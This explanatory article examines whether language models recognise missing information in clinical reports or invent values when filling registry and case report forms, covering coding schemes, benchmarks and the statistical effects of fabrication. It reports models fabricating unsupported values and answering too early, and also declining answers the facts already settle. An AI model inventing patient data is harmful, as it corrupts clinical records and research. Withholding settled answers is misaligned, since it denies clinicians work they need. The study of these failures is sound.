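# Whether language models recognise missing information in clinical reports instead of inventing a value

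## What is a model asked to do when it fills in a form from a report?

Clinical data abstraction means reading a patient's medical records and entering selected facts into a fixed set of fields, such as tumour grade or blood pressure. Hospitals and researchers need the fields because a computer cannot easily count or compare what doctors write in prose. Trained staff have long done this work by hand, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of it.

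Many fields on such a form have no answer in the report. The right entry for these fields is "unknown", "not applicable", "not stated" or a blank, and a system that enters a value anyway has made up a fact about a patient.

### Reports, registries and case report forms

A clinical report is a health professional's record of what an examination, test or visit showed. Pathologists, doctors who identify diseases by studying cells and tissue under a microscope, write pathology reports. According to the US National Cancer Institute's guide *Pathology Reports*, these typically have a gross description (what the specimen looks like to the naked eye, including its size and weight), a microscopic description and a final diagnosis. A comments section may follow, mentioning any tests still in progress. Radiologists write up scans and X-rays under two main headings, describing the images in detail under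 Findings and summarising them under Impression.

A registry is a standing database that records the same fields for every patient with a given disease or procedure. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Registry* explains that researchers use cancer registries to compare treatments and study survival, and that health departments use them to investigate suspected clusters of cases. Cancer registrars fill in these registries. For each patient, a registrar compiles an "abstract", a running summary from diagnosis through treatment to the end of life. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Registrars* distinguishes hospital registries from state or central registries, which gather data from many hospitals. Staff who read records and code the answers, in cancer care and elsewhere, are also called abstractors.

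A case report form, or CRF, does a similar job for a single study, with a fixed list of fields that the study collects for each patient. ACRP's *Case Report Form (CRF)* quotes the international guideline on clinical trials, which defines the form as a tool for recording the information that the trial's protocol requires. The investigator who treats the participants reports that information to the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial.

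*Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) describes manual abstraction as slow, costly and a source of error. Its task involved extracting 25 fields from each of 1,113 reports on cancers of the mouth, or 27,825 entries in total.

### How a language model fills the form

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text. To fill in a form, a program builds the prompt from the report and the definitions of the form's fields. The model returns values for the fields, and the program stores them.

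Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, describe the procedure for filling in a form from each of 290 notes from the emergency department of a hospital in Turin. The form has 134 items and is used for research on patients who arrive short of breath or after a brief loss of consciousness. Each item has a fixed list of allowed values, such as yes or no, or below, within or above the norm, and every list includes "unknown". The program sends a separate prompt for each item, containing a description of the model's role, a short introduction to the group of items, an instruction for that item with its allowed values, and the full note. The model answers with one value. Each note therefore takes 134 calls, and a mistake on one item cannot carry over into the next.

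One of the Turin notes describes a patient who is alert, confused at times and calm, with a blood pressure of 110/70, a heart rate of 80, a breathing rate of 20, an oxygen saturation of 94% and a normal temperature. That is enough to fill in six items on the form. For some of these, the model has to translate numbers into the form's terms, so the heart rate becomes "normocardic" and the blood pressure becomes "normotensive". The correct answer for the other 128 items is "unknown".

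This is a typical note. The clinicians who prepared the correct answers found 5.7 entries per note on average, and found none in a fifth of the notes. Across the whole collection, "unknown" is the right answer for about 96% of note-item pairs. Other forms are less sparse, particularly those designed for one type of report, but most fields on a long general form are normally empty.

Set-ups vary. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. Their software reads the prompts for each task from a configuration file and converts the model's output into JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value.

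Because generative models write free text, a program has to parse the answer and check it against the allowed values. That check catches "grade: moderate" where the form requires a number, but not an invented answer that is on the list. In a pilot by Kaczmarek and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, gave only allowed values, yet about 8% of its entries were wrong.

To find such errors, researchers score the system against a reference standard, which is a set of human answers. In Turin the clinicians marked the passage that supported each value, so the standard could not include a value with no supporting text. Spaanderman and colleagues had between one and nine people annotate each set of reports, and settled disagreements by discussion or with a further reader. People disagree quite often, and on the Czech sarcoma reports, which nine people read, the annotators' average agreement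 with each other was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.76 against their consensus.

Models also seem to be less accurate when they must search more text. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson and Castillo (2026) tested a model on questions from the American College of Cardiology's national registry, using unprocessed patient records instead of a single report. Although experienced abstractors had already narrowed down the documents for each question, the model was still far less accurate than human abstractors. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on single reports can do a registrar's whole job.

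### A worked example

Suppose a breast core biopsy report reads, in full: "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, ER positive, HER2 pending." In a core biopsy, a doctor removes small samples from the suspicious area through a hollow needle. Invasive ductal carcinoma is the most common type of breast cancer, and grade 2 means the cells look moderately abnormal. ER is the oestrogen receptor, a protein that makes a tumour more likely to respond to hormone therapy. HER2 is another protein that some drugs target.

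The registry's form has five fields:

- **Grade.** The report gives it: 2.
- **ER.** The report gives it: positive.
- **HER2.** The report mentions the test but has no result. The right entry is a null answer.
- **Tumour size.** The report has nothing on it. A needle takes out only samples, and the American Cancer Society's *Your Breast Pathology Report* explains that the size-based part of cancer staging has to wait until a surgeon has removed the whole tumour.
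- **Number of lymph nodes examined.** The report has nothing on this either. After surgery a pathologist might write that 2 of 15 nodes contained cancer. Here a zero may look harmless, but it would assert that nobody examined any nodes. Doctors sometimes biopsy an enlarged node on the same occasion as the breast, and the result could be in another document.

The report gives values for two of the five fields. The other three, HER2, tumour size and lymph nodes, are silent fields, meaning fields for which the report gives no value. Needle biopsy reports contain less information than surgical ones, as the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen notes, so these gaps don't mean the report was careless. A field may also be empty for several other reasons.

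Whether a value is missing depends on the text the model is given. A patient's tumour has a size, which a scan may already have measured, and a registrar with the full chart could look it up. But if the model has only a biopsy report that doesn't give the size, it should enter a null answer in whatever wording the form prescribes.

Whatever a system enters, the result is one of five outcomes.

| Does the report give a value? | What the system returns | Outcome | In the example |
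|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same value | Correct value | Grade: 2 |
| Yes | A different value | Wrong value | Grade: 3 |
| Yes | A null answer | Omission | ER: unknown |
| No | A null answer | Correct null answer | Tumour size: unknown |
| No | A value | Fabricated value | HER2: negative |

A fabricated value counts as an error even if it later turns out to be true. If a system records a tumour as HER2 negative when nothing in the report supports that, the entry is still an error even if the laboratory confirms the result a week later.

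The fabrication rate, also called the over-answer rate or false answer rate, is the share of silent fields (those the report gives no value for) for which a system returns a value. If a model enters "negative" for HER2 and "0" for lymph nodes but leaves tumour size unknown, it has filled two of three silent fields, so its fabrication rate is 67%. The rate excludes grade and ER, which the report does give, so a model can get every reported field right and still have a high fabrication rate.

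The scheme is older than language models. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* set out almost the same categories for a 1993 evaluation of programs that filled templates from texts, including some on joint ventures between companies. The scoring software sorted each entry into correct, partial (a near match), incorrect, missing, spurious or noncommittal. Noncommittal meant that both the program and the human answer key had left the field blank. Chinchor and Sundheim left these entries out of the scores because a blank could mean either that the program had correctly detected that the information was absent or that it had failed to find anything. If blanks had counted, a crude program that found almost nothing would have earned credit for every field that was also blank in the answer key.

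The word "abstention" is ambiguous in the same way. It covers any case where the system gives no value, whether because the report doesn't contain one or because the system has low confidence in its answer. "Tumour size: unknown" could be the output in either case.

### Where the "unanswerable question" came from

Much of what researchers know about fields whose values are missing from a report comes from work on question answering, because a field is easily turned into a question. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2023) describes a system for selecting study participants that used simple rules to turn criteria into questions. For example, "ALCOHOL-ABUSE" became a question about whether the patient currently drinks more than the recommended weekly limit. A field with no value in the report corresponds to what this literature calls an unanswerable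 question, one whose answer is not in the supplied text.

Early tests of machine reading had few questions that the text couldn't answer. In the best known, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in the accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that this guarantee let a system pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the paragraph supported it.

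SQuAD 2.0 addressed this by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions. Paid online workers wrote each question while looking at a paragraph. The question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

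A strong system of the time scored 85.8 out of 100 on the old questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. A system of the same design, trained and tested on the new set, scored 66.3. On the new set, people scored 89.5, and a program that refused every question would have scored 48.9. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the plausible wrong answer about half the time.

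Ordinary clinical reports contain plausible wrong answers. For example, a pathologist's gross description gives the size of the tissue sample. In a biopsy report, that could be the only measurement in millimetres, and a system extracting the tumour size could mistakenly use it.

*RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) brought the format to radiology, with 3,074 questions on 1,009 reports from 100 intensive care patients. Its unanswerable questions arose differently, because physicians wrote the questions after seeing only the referral, the note in which a doctor explains why a patient needs the scan. They then looked for answers in the finished report, searching the Findings and the Impression separately, and sometimes found none. The *RadQA* data release (Soni and Roberts, 2022) shows a report for which the question "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" has an answer in the Findings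 ("enlarged in size") but none in the Impression. Of the 6,148 pairs of question and section, 1,754 have no answer.

This is closer to filling in a form, since whoever designs a registry also chooses the fields before the reports exist. However, RadQA requires an exact phrase from the report, while a form usually needs a coded value, so RadQA does not test steps such as turning a heart rate of 80 into "normocardic".

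Sinha and McDonald (2026) have since tested current models on RadQA. Their paper, *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, splits the task into deciding whether the report answers the question and, if it does, which words contain the answer. A model that answers when the report doesn't contain the answer gives what they call a false answer, which is a fabricated value in the table above and puts an unsupported statement in front of a clinician. A model that declines to answer when the report does contain the answer makes an omission, which they call "over-abstention", and the clinician has to go back to the full text.

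Physicians do not always agree on whether a report answers a question. Soni and colleagues examined 100 questions on which their two annotators had differed, and in 27 of them one annotator had marked an answer where the other had marked none. One question asked about fluid in the interstitial spaces, which are within the lung tissue. One physician chose a phrase about fluid around the lung. The other judged that the report did not answer the question, and that judgement became the reference standard.

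## What kinds of missing information must a model tell apart?

A field can lack a value for several reasons, and staff need to know which one applies. If a result is pending, a registrar should check again later. If nobody ran the test, there is nothing to wait for. If the laboratory ran the test and found nothing, the field does have a value, which is "negative".

Six situations are easy to confuse:

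- **Not applicable.** The field cannot have a value for this patient, such as the date of the last menstrual period for a man.
- **Not stated.** A value may well exist, but the report does not give it. A report might describe a tumour without mentioning its size.
- **Test not done.** The report shows that nobody ran the test: "HER2 testing not performed".
- **Result pending.** Someone has ordered the test but the result isn't back: "HER2 pending".
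- **Cannot be determined.** Someone tried to get an answer and failed, for example because the sample contained too little tumour to test.
- **Explicitly negative.** Someone looked for the finding and it was not there: "HER2 negative", or "no cancer in the lymph nodes".

An explicit negative is a value and is entered in the form as one. The other five situations call for a null answer, but not always the same one. If a report never mentions a test, a model that enters "test not done" has invented a claim about the patient's care, even though it has left the result blank.

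The biopsy report in the worked example gives no value for three fields. HER2 is the easy one to classify, because the report lists the result as pending.

If a needle biopsy report gives no tumour size, the model should record the size as "not stated". "Not applicable" would be wrong because the tumour does have a size, and "cannot be determined" would be wrong because the pathologist did not write that.

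The report also doesn't give the number of lymph nodes examined or indicate whether any were sampled, so "not done" would be as much a guess as 0.

### How official schemes encode the difference

Cancer registries in the United States and Canada follow standards from NAACCR, the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries. For HER2 in breast cancer, Ruhl and Hofferkamp (2024), in *Site-Specific Data Item (SSDI) Manual*, give four codes under item 3855, "HER2 Overall Summary":

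- **0** is for a negative result, and its label reads "HER2 negative; equivocal".
- **1** is for a positive result.
- **7** is for a result that is still missing: "Test ordered, results not in chart".
- **9** is for the remaining cases. The record may have nothing on HER2, the result may be borderline or impossible to determine, or nobody may have done the test, as far as the registrar can tell.

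The biopsy in the example therefore gets code 7. Code 9 covers three of the six situations: not stated, test not done, and cannot be determined.

Registries used to distinguish more kinds of missing information. In the American College of Surgeons' *CS Site-Specific Factor 15* (2011), the earlier version of the same item, 997 meant that a test was ordered but its results were not in the chart, 998 that the test was not done, and 999 that there was no information. NAACCR merged the last two categories for patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards, so researchers can no longer count untested patients from this field alone.

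The 2011 codes put "borderline" and "equivocal" together under 030, but the current table lists "equivocal" under 0 and "borderline" under 9. A model that treats the two words as synonyms, as most readers would, could easily pick the wrong code.

"Not applicable" is even more misleading. In NAACCR's scheme, it is an administrative code, ending in 8, for an item that is relevant to the patient but not required by the registry's governing body. HER2 has no such code, because doctors need it to work out the stage of a breast cancer. If a registrar uses "not applicable" for a required item, the software flags an error.

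Ruhl and Hofferkamp give different rules for items that make no medical sense for a patient. An item that belongs to a different type of cancer stays blank. The score from Oncotype DX, a test that predicts whether invasive breast cancer will return, gets the code XX6, "Not applicable: in situ case", when the cancer has not spread beyond the ducts where it began. So a model can't work out from the ordinary meaning of the words whether a field that doesn't apply should be left blank or given a special code.

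Labels also differ between countries. The Australian government's health statistics agency, AIHW, labelled code 7 of its HER2 item "Unknown (test results not available)", whereas the American scheme uses code 9 for "unknown".

Pathologists make finer distinctions than registries do. *Template for Reporting Results of Biomarker Testing of Specimens from Patients* (Allison and Krishnamurti, 2025) is a College of American Pathologists checklist for breast cancer reports. Laboratories can test for HER2 by staining the protein or by counting copies of its gene, a method called in situ hybridisation (ISH). For ISH, the checklist's options include "Not performed", "Pending", "Negative (not amplified, Group 5 result)" and "Cannot be determined (explain)".

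The options for the protein stain include "Cannot be determined (explain)" but neither "Not performed" nor "Pending", because laboratories fill in the core items only for tests they have performed. If the laboratory skipped the stain, that part of the report is missing, and a model reading the report cannot tell whether the test was never done or the result is in another document. SEER's *Biomarkers*, a training page from the National Cancer Institute's registry programme, lists addenda and separate molecular pathology reports among the places where such results appear.

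In these checklists, "not identified" means that the pathologist looked for something and it was not there. Ruhl and Hofferkamp warn registrars not to confuse this with searching the medical record and finding nothing. If an item has no special code for "not identified", registrars enter it as negative.

The most detailed list is *DataAbsentReason* (2019) from HL7, an international organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data. HL7's FHIR standard lets one hospital system send another either a value or a code for why the value is missing, and the list has 15 such codes. The broadest, "unknown", means that a value should exist but the sender does not know it. Four narrower codes sit under it: "asked-unknown", "temp-unknown", "not-asked" and "asked-declined".

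The others are "masked" (hidden for privacy or security), "not-applicable", "unsupported", "as-text", "error", "not-performed", "not-permitted" and three for numerical faults ("not-a-number", "negative-infinity" and "positive-infinity"). "As-text" means the content is in the written narrative instead of the coded field, as in many hospital records before data extraction.

The table matches the six situations to the closest entry in each scheme.

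| Situation | NAACCR code for HER2 | Pathologists' option for HER2 by ISH | HL7 FHIR code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | None | None | not-applicable |
| Not stated | 9 | None | unknown |
| Test not done | 9 | Not performed | not-performed |
| Result pending | 7 | Pending | temp-unknown |
| Cannot be determined | 9 | Cannot be determined (explain) | No exact match |
| Explicitly negative | 0 | Negative (not amplified, Group 5 result) | None needed: the system sends the value |

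Research forms are often simpler. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of emergency notes from the same project as the Turin notes. Its 132-item form, like the Turin one, has "unknown" as its only null answer. A single null answer is easier for a model to get right, but it doesn't distinguish a pending test from one that nobody ordered.

### Hard cases and permitted inference

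Some notes contain evidence for an answer but not the answer itself. Suppose a note lists metformin among a patient's medicines but never mentions diabetes. Most people who take metformin have diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), an experiment on emergency notes, deliberately included diseases that only a medicine implied. The scoring accepted both "present" and "unknown" because the note did not settle whether the patient had the disease. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a registry needs one rule so that two hospitals don't record the same patient differently.

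Vague wording can lead a model to give the wrong reason for a missing value. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested models on fields from the pathologists' breast cancer checklists. In one artificial test case, the only text under "Glandular Differentiation", a component of tumour grade, was "Tumor is malignant". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, returned "Cannot be determined". "Not stated" would have been better, because "Cannot be determined" implies that a pathologist tried to score the tumour and could not. The answer key had "Score 3", which the text doesn't support either.

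When a doctor rules out a disease, the note may name it even though the patient does not have it. "Pulmonary embolism ruled out" is an explicit negative, so the right entry is "no". A crude search for the disease name would wrongly enter "yes". A model can also wrongly enter "unknown", which loses a fact the doctor established. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Vera Zúñiga ran on a laptop, entered "unknown" for 17% of the documented negatives.

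A value from an earlier visit may not answer the question on the form, even if it is a real value for the right patient. For blood tests and similar laboratory values, Ruhl and Hofferkamp accept only results from no earlier than about three months before diagnosis, and normally only those from before treatment. If the chart contains only older results, the registrar codes the test as not done or unknown. A HER2 result can also be in the chart but not count. If a tumour has both invasive and in situ parts and the laboratory tested only the in situ part, the correct code is 9, whatever the result was.

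It would be simple to forbid inference altogether, but registrars infer things all the time, and the rules often require it. The manual has several examples:

- A laboratory report gives an ovarian cancer patient's CA-125, a tumour marker, as 69, with a normal range below 35. No doctor has commented on it. The registrar may infer that it is elevated.
- A doctor reports an AFP, a marker of liver cancer, of 750 without interpreting it, and there is no normal range in the record. The registrar should code the interpretation as unknown, and not rely on the background figures in the manual.
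- A doctor reports a CEA, a marker of bowel cancer, of 450, again without interpreting it. The manual's background figure for a high normal result is 5. The registrar may code it as elevated, because the result is so extreme that common sense settles it.

No formula distinguishes the AFP case from the CEA case. Other rules are stricter, and some allow inference in only one direction. A registrar who has only the Oncotype DX score may work out the risk level from it, but one who has only the risk level must not make up a score. The registrar must not infer how a breast cancer responded to treatment before surgery. Only a statement from the managing doctor counts, so if the only document is the pathology report from the operation, the registrar enters code 9.

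Sometimes a rule assigns a value to a finding that the report doesn't mention. In vulvar cancer, if a scan or operation covered the groin lymph nodes and the report doesn't mention involvement, the registrar assumes that the nodes were negative. If there was no scan, biopsy or operation, the registrar records a 9 instead. The model therefore has to account for what the examination covered as well as what the report contains.

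Rules can also produce numbers that appear nowhere in the report. Registrars record a PSA (a prostate cancer marker) of "less than 5" as 4.9. Someone checking that entry against the report could mistake it for an invented value.

So whoever is responsible for the form has to decide, item by item, what a model may infer. For North American cancer registries, NAACCR has done this in a manual of several hundred pages. For a research form, the investigators have to do it themselves. In the Italian project, clinicians tried out the form on some notes, and Labruna and colleagues report that several ambiguous items were revised by consensus before the final annotation. A fabricated value can then be defined as one that neither the report nor the form's rules support. Without such rules, nobody can say whether "diabetes: yes" for the patient on metformin is correct or fabricated.

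### What happens when missing counts as normal

A common shortcut is to treat anything a note does not mention as normal or absent. Khandekar and colleagues built this convention into *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), the standard test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. The convention has some basis in practice, since doctors don't write down every symptom a patient lacks, but they also leave out things they never checked.

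Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, measured the problems the shortcut causes. The study used six calculators that emergency doctors rely on: HEART for chest pain, CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for clots in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault for kidney function. Doctors care more about a score's category, such as low or high risk, than about the exact number.

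In the proposed system, a language model reads the note and labels each input as present (with its value), explicitly absent, or unknown. It must quote the supporting words, and any claim whose quotation isn't in the note becomes "unknown". Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest scores still possible. If both fall into the same category, the code returns that category. Otherwise, it prompts the doctor for only the inputs that could change the category.

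The HEART score, for example, adds up points for the patient's history, the electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each part is worth 0 to 2 points. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk.

Suppose the note documents everything except troponin and the points so far add up to 2. Troponin could add 0, 1 or 2, so the final score is between 2 and 4. Scores of 2 and 3 are low risk but 4 is moderate, so the system prompts for the troponin result. If it treated the missing result as normal, it would add 0 and classify the patient as low risk, which would be wrong if the true troponin was worth 2 points. For a patient with 0 points so far, the final score can't be higher than 2, so the risk is low whatever the troponin is and the system doesn't prompt for it.

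If the ECG is missing too, and the other parts again add up to 2, the score could be anywhere from 2 to 6, so the system asks for one of the two results. If the troponin is worth 2 points, the range narrows to 4 to 6, which is all moderate risk, and the system no longer needs the ECG. If the troponin is worth 0, the range is 2 to 4, and the system still needs the ECG.

To test this, Vera Zúñiga generated 1,200 artificial patients, 200 for each calculator. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and by design half of the notes did not contain enough to settle the category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program played the part of the doctor answering questions. The comparison also included an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the note and decided for itself when to ask, calculate or answer. These were the results when the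 simulated doctor answered accurately:

| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Answered too early | Risk category too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ask only if it could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| AI agent decides | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 40.0% | 8.5% |

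Treating missing as normal put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low. Doctors call this under-triage, and it is the more dangerous kind of error because a patient who needs treatment may be sent home. More accurate reading would not have prevented it, since 8.2% of patients were still under-triaged when the system received the documented facts directly, without a model reading the reports.

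The convention becomes less accurate as more inputs are missing. In further simulations with perfect extraction, it was right for 96.4% of patients when 10% of inputs were missing, 89.9% when 30% were missing and 82.4% when half were missing. The method of asking only useful questions stayed above 99% throughout.

Overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors. In another version of the test, the simulated doctor sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong. The question-asking system's accuracy fell to 87.0%, mostly because it declined to answer when it couldn't get the decisive fact, and declining counted as an error. The shortcut scored slightly higher, at 88.0%, but still under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the question-asking system. The agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases.

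The agent's one clear advantage was on a set of messier notes, full of abbreviations and typing errors, where it was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the question-asking system with Haiku. Leaving the decision to code is therefore not always the most accurate option, and the main reasons to do it are that code never answers too early and that people can check its reasoning.

These accuracy figures are probably optimistic. The notes were artificial and tidier than real ones, and they were written by a model from the same family as the extractor. A small comparison with notes by a Qwen model suggested the shared family raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The doctor was a simple simulation, and only one physician reviewed the rules for the calculators. The 8.5% also depends on the choice to leave out 30% of the inputs, so it is not an estimate of how many real patients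 would be harmed.

Vera Zúñiga examined 584 published case reports of real patients from MedCalc-Bench, covering five of the six calculators. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. The share was 90% for PERC, where a single failed criterion decides the result, but 13% for HEART. A system that gives a category for any of the other 48% without asking for more information must be guessing some of what is missing.

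Treating missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's category for 69% of the reports. This figure is less useful than the 52% because it is harder to interpret. The benchmark's own answers also treat missing inputs as normal, so some of the mismatches must come from differences between Haiku's and the benchmark's input values for the same reports. For HEART, only 73% of the inputs matched.

Models can also be too cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), by Watanabe and colleagues, tests whether models recognise when the known facts settle a clinical score. According to Vera Zúñiga's summary of the results, models sometimes gave a category when the facts left it open, and sometimes declined to give one when the facts settled it. In the HEART example, a model would make the second error if it refused to give a category for the patient with 0 points because the troponin is missing, although no troponin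 result could change the category. Telling a model to answer "unknown" more often might reduce the first error but would probably make the second more common.

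## Why can an invented value do more harm in a registry than a blank?

Anyone who analyses registry data can see a blank and allow for it, but an invented value looks like any other value. How much an error matters also depends on who sees it next. An emergency doctor who gets a wrong risk score may notice the error because the patient is in the room, but a registry entry can sit unread for years and then go into a statistic with thousands of others.

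### From one report to a published figure

The SEER programme receives about 900,000 new cases a year from registries covering 48% of the US population, and the National Cancer Database receives 1.5 million records a year from more than 1,400 hospitals, according to speakers at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Enabling 21st Century Applications for Cancer Surveillance Through Enhanced Registries and Beyond* (2025). Researchers use such data to study survival, estimate incidence (the number of new cases in a population over a given period) and compare hospitals. One analysis found better survival from stage 3 breast cancer at the National Cancer Institute's designated centres than at community hospitals. Trial staff can also search a registry for patients who might be eligible.

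If, in the biopsy report from the worked example, the model enters HER2 as code 0 (negative) instead of code 7 (results not in the chart), nobody at the hospital will have a reason to look for the result later.

The hospital then sends its record to a central registry, which merges it with records of the same tumour from other sources. Staff there generally can't open the patient's medical record. *Validation of Prostate-Specific Antigen Laboratory Values* (Adamo, Boten and colleagues, 2017) explains that registry staff compare each code with the supporting text that the registrar took from the medical record. That works well for catching typing slips. But if a model wrote both the code and the text, the same invented result could appear in both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

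Researchers receive the finished registry data two to three years after diagnosis. If the invented value is "HER2 negative" but the tumour was HER2 positive, a study of HER2-negative cancer will include a patient with a different disease. If she received trastuzumab, a drug that targets HER2, her treatment will differ too, and in a comparison of hospitals, hers would appear to have given her a drug that could not help her.

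One patient with an invented value makes no visible difference to a national statistic. The harm depends on the ratio of invented entries to genuine ones, and in some registry fields most entries can be invented.

### The arithmetic of rare fields

Suppose a registry runs a model over 100,000 reports to fill in a field, and only 2% of the reports state its value. The model finds 95% of the stated values and has a fabrication rate of 1%.

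The 2,000 reports that contain a value produce 1,900 correct entries and 100 omissions. The other 98,000 reports produce 980 fabricated values. The registry has 2,880 values in this field, and 34% of them are invented.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The model was right about 1,900 stated values and 97,020 reports that gave no value, for an accuracy of 98.9%.

In general, let *p* be the share of reports that state a value, *s* the share of those values that the system finds, and *f* the fabrication rate. The invented share of the recorded values is then

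*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

With *s* at 95% and *f* at 1%, the result depends heavily on how common the value is:

| Reports that state a value | Genuine values recorded | Invented values recorded | Invented share of recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 17% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
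| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |

From the 10% row down, the number of invented values hardly changes, because nearly all the reports lack the value, but the number of genuine values falls, so the invented share rises. On the Turin emergency notes, where about 4% of fields have an answer, the same model would invent about a fifth of the values it recorded. To keep the invented share below 5% in a field that 2% of reports answer, the fabrication rate could be no higher than about 0.1%.

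The calculation assumes one fabrication rate for every field, but real models' rates vary between fields. A model might invent tumour sizes much more often than unusual gene mutations, for example. Someone could remove every invented value by rereading only the 2,880 reports with a recorded value, without opening the other 97,120.

Cancer registries had this problem long before they had language models. Sherman, Button and colleagues (2014) point out in *Misclassification of sex* that random coding errors accumulate in rare categories. About 100 times more women than men develop breast cancer, so a registry has about 100 times as many chances to miscode a woman as male as to miscode a man as female. The Cancer Registry of Greater California (CRGC) reviewed 146 tumours in 2015 as part of its work on male breast cancer and changed the recorded sex of 19 patients. It already had documentation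 that 17 of them were female. With 100 women for every man, miscoding only 0.15% of the women would mean that 13% of the patients recorded as men were women, which is roughly the proportion CRGC corrected (19 of 146).

### Why a declared gap is easier to handle

When an analyst knows that a value is missing, the simplest option is to leave out the patients concerned. The analyst can also give "unknown" its own row in the table or use multiple imputation. In multiple imputation, the analyst fits a statistical model to the patients whose values are known, uses it to draw a plausible value for each gap, and repeats the draw perhaps 20 times to make 20 complete datasets. The analyst then runs the analysis on each dataset and averages the results. The more the results differ, the more uncertainty the gaps have added, and the wider the margin of error.

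Multiple imputation normally assumes that values are "missing at random", meaning that among patients who are alike in everything the registry records, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If doctors tend to leave out the stage when a cancer is very advanced, and nothing else in the data reflects that, the imputed stages will be too early.

Imputation also makes up values, but the analyst knows which ones they are, draws each of them many times, and reports the extra uncertainty. A value fabricated by a language model amounts to a single draw from an unknown method, and because it isn't labelled as made up, the analyst treats it as an observation.

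Epidemiologists call the resulting error misclassification. Suppose the rare field in the earlier example records an aggressive type of tumour. The reports of all 2,000 patients with this type mention it. Half of these patients are alive after two years, compared with 80% of everyone else. The model records the tumour type for 1,900 of them and for 980 other patients picked at random. Two-year survival in the recorded group is then 60%, because a third of the group never had this type of tumour. The true gap in survival is 30 percentage points, but the gap in the registry data is 20.

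The 100 omissions add 100 patients to a group of more than 97,000, which lowers that group's survival by only 0.03 percentage points. Fabricated values also distort the case count more than omissions do. Omissions alone would make the count 5% too low, but with the fabricated values it is 44% too high.

A bigger registry would not correct systematic errors from invented values, and it would make the wrong answer look more precise. The *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024), from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), notes that systematic errors would remain even in an infinitely large study.

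In the example, the errors were unrelated to survival, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. According to EFSA, this usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. But there are exceptions, and two of them could easily apply to a model that fills in registries.

One exception arises when errors in two fields are correlated. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) gives the example of people who report both their exposure to a hazard and their illness on the same questionnaire. Similarly, a model may fill in both the treatment and the outcome from one report. If it bases both entries on a passage it has misread, the data could show a link between treatment and outcome that does not exist.

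The other exception concerns comparisons between areas instead of individuals. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows that random misclassification exaggerates effects in these comparisons. In the model above, the recorded share of patients with some feature is 1% plus 0.94 times the true share. Two counties with true shares of 10% and 30% would have recorded shares of 10.4% and 29.2%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 18.8, but the counties' death rates stay the same, so each percentage point seems to account for about 6% more deaths than it does.

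Invented values can also create false differences between hospitals. If 2% of patients at each of two hospitals have the aggressive tumour, but one hospital uses the model and the other relies on careful registrars, the first will report 2.9% and the second 2%. Someone might then spend months looking for an environmental cause for the difference.

There is little reason to expect fabricated values to be spread randomly across patients. They can occur only in fields that the report doesn't address, and sicker patients tend to have more of these.

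### What edit checks catch

Registries run automatic checks, called edits, on their records. A program can reject a grade of 7 on a scale that stops at 3, a date of surgery before the date of birth, or the code for female in a patient with prostate cancer. The Kentucky Cancer Registry also uses the link between cancer site and sex to fill a gap. On its *Sex* coding page, it tells registrars to enter "male" when the sex is unknown and the cancer is in a male genital organ.

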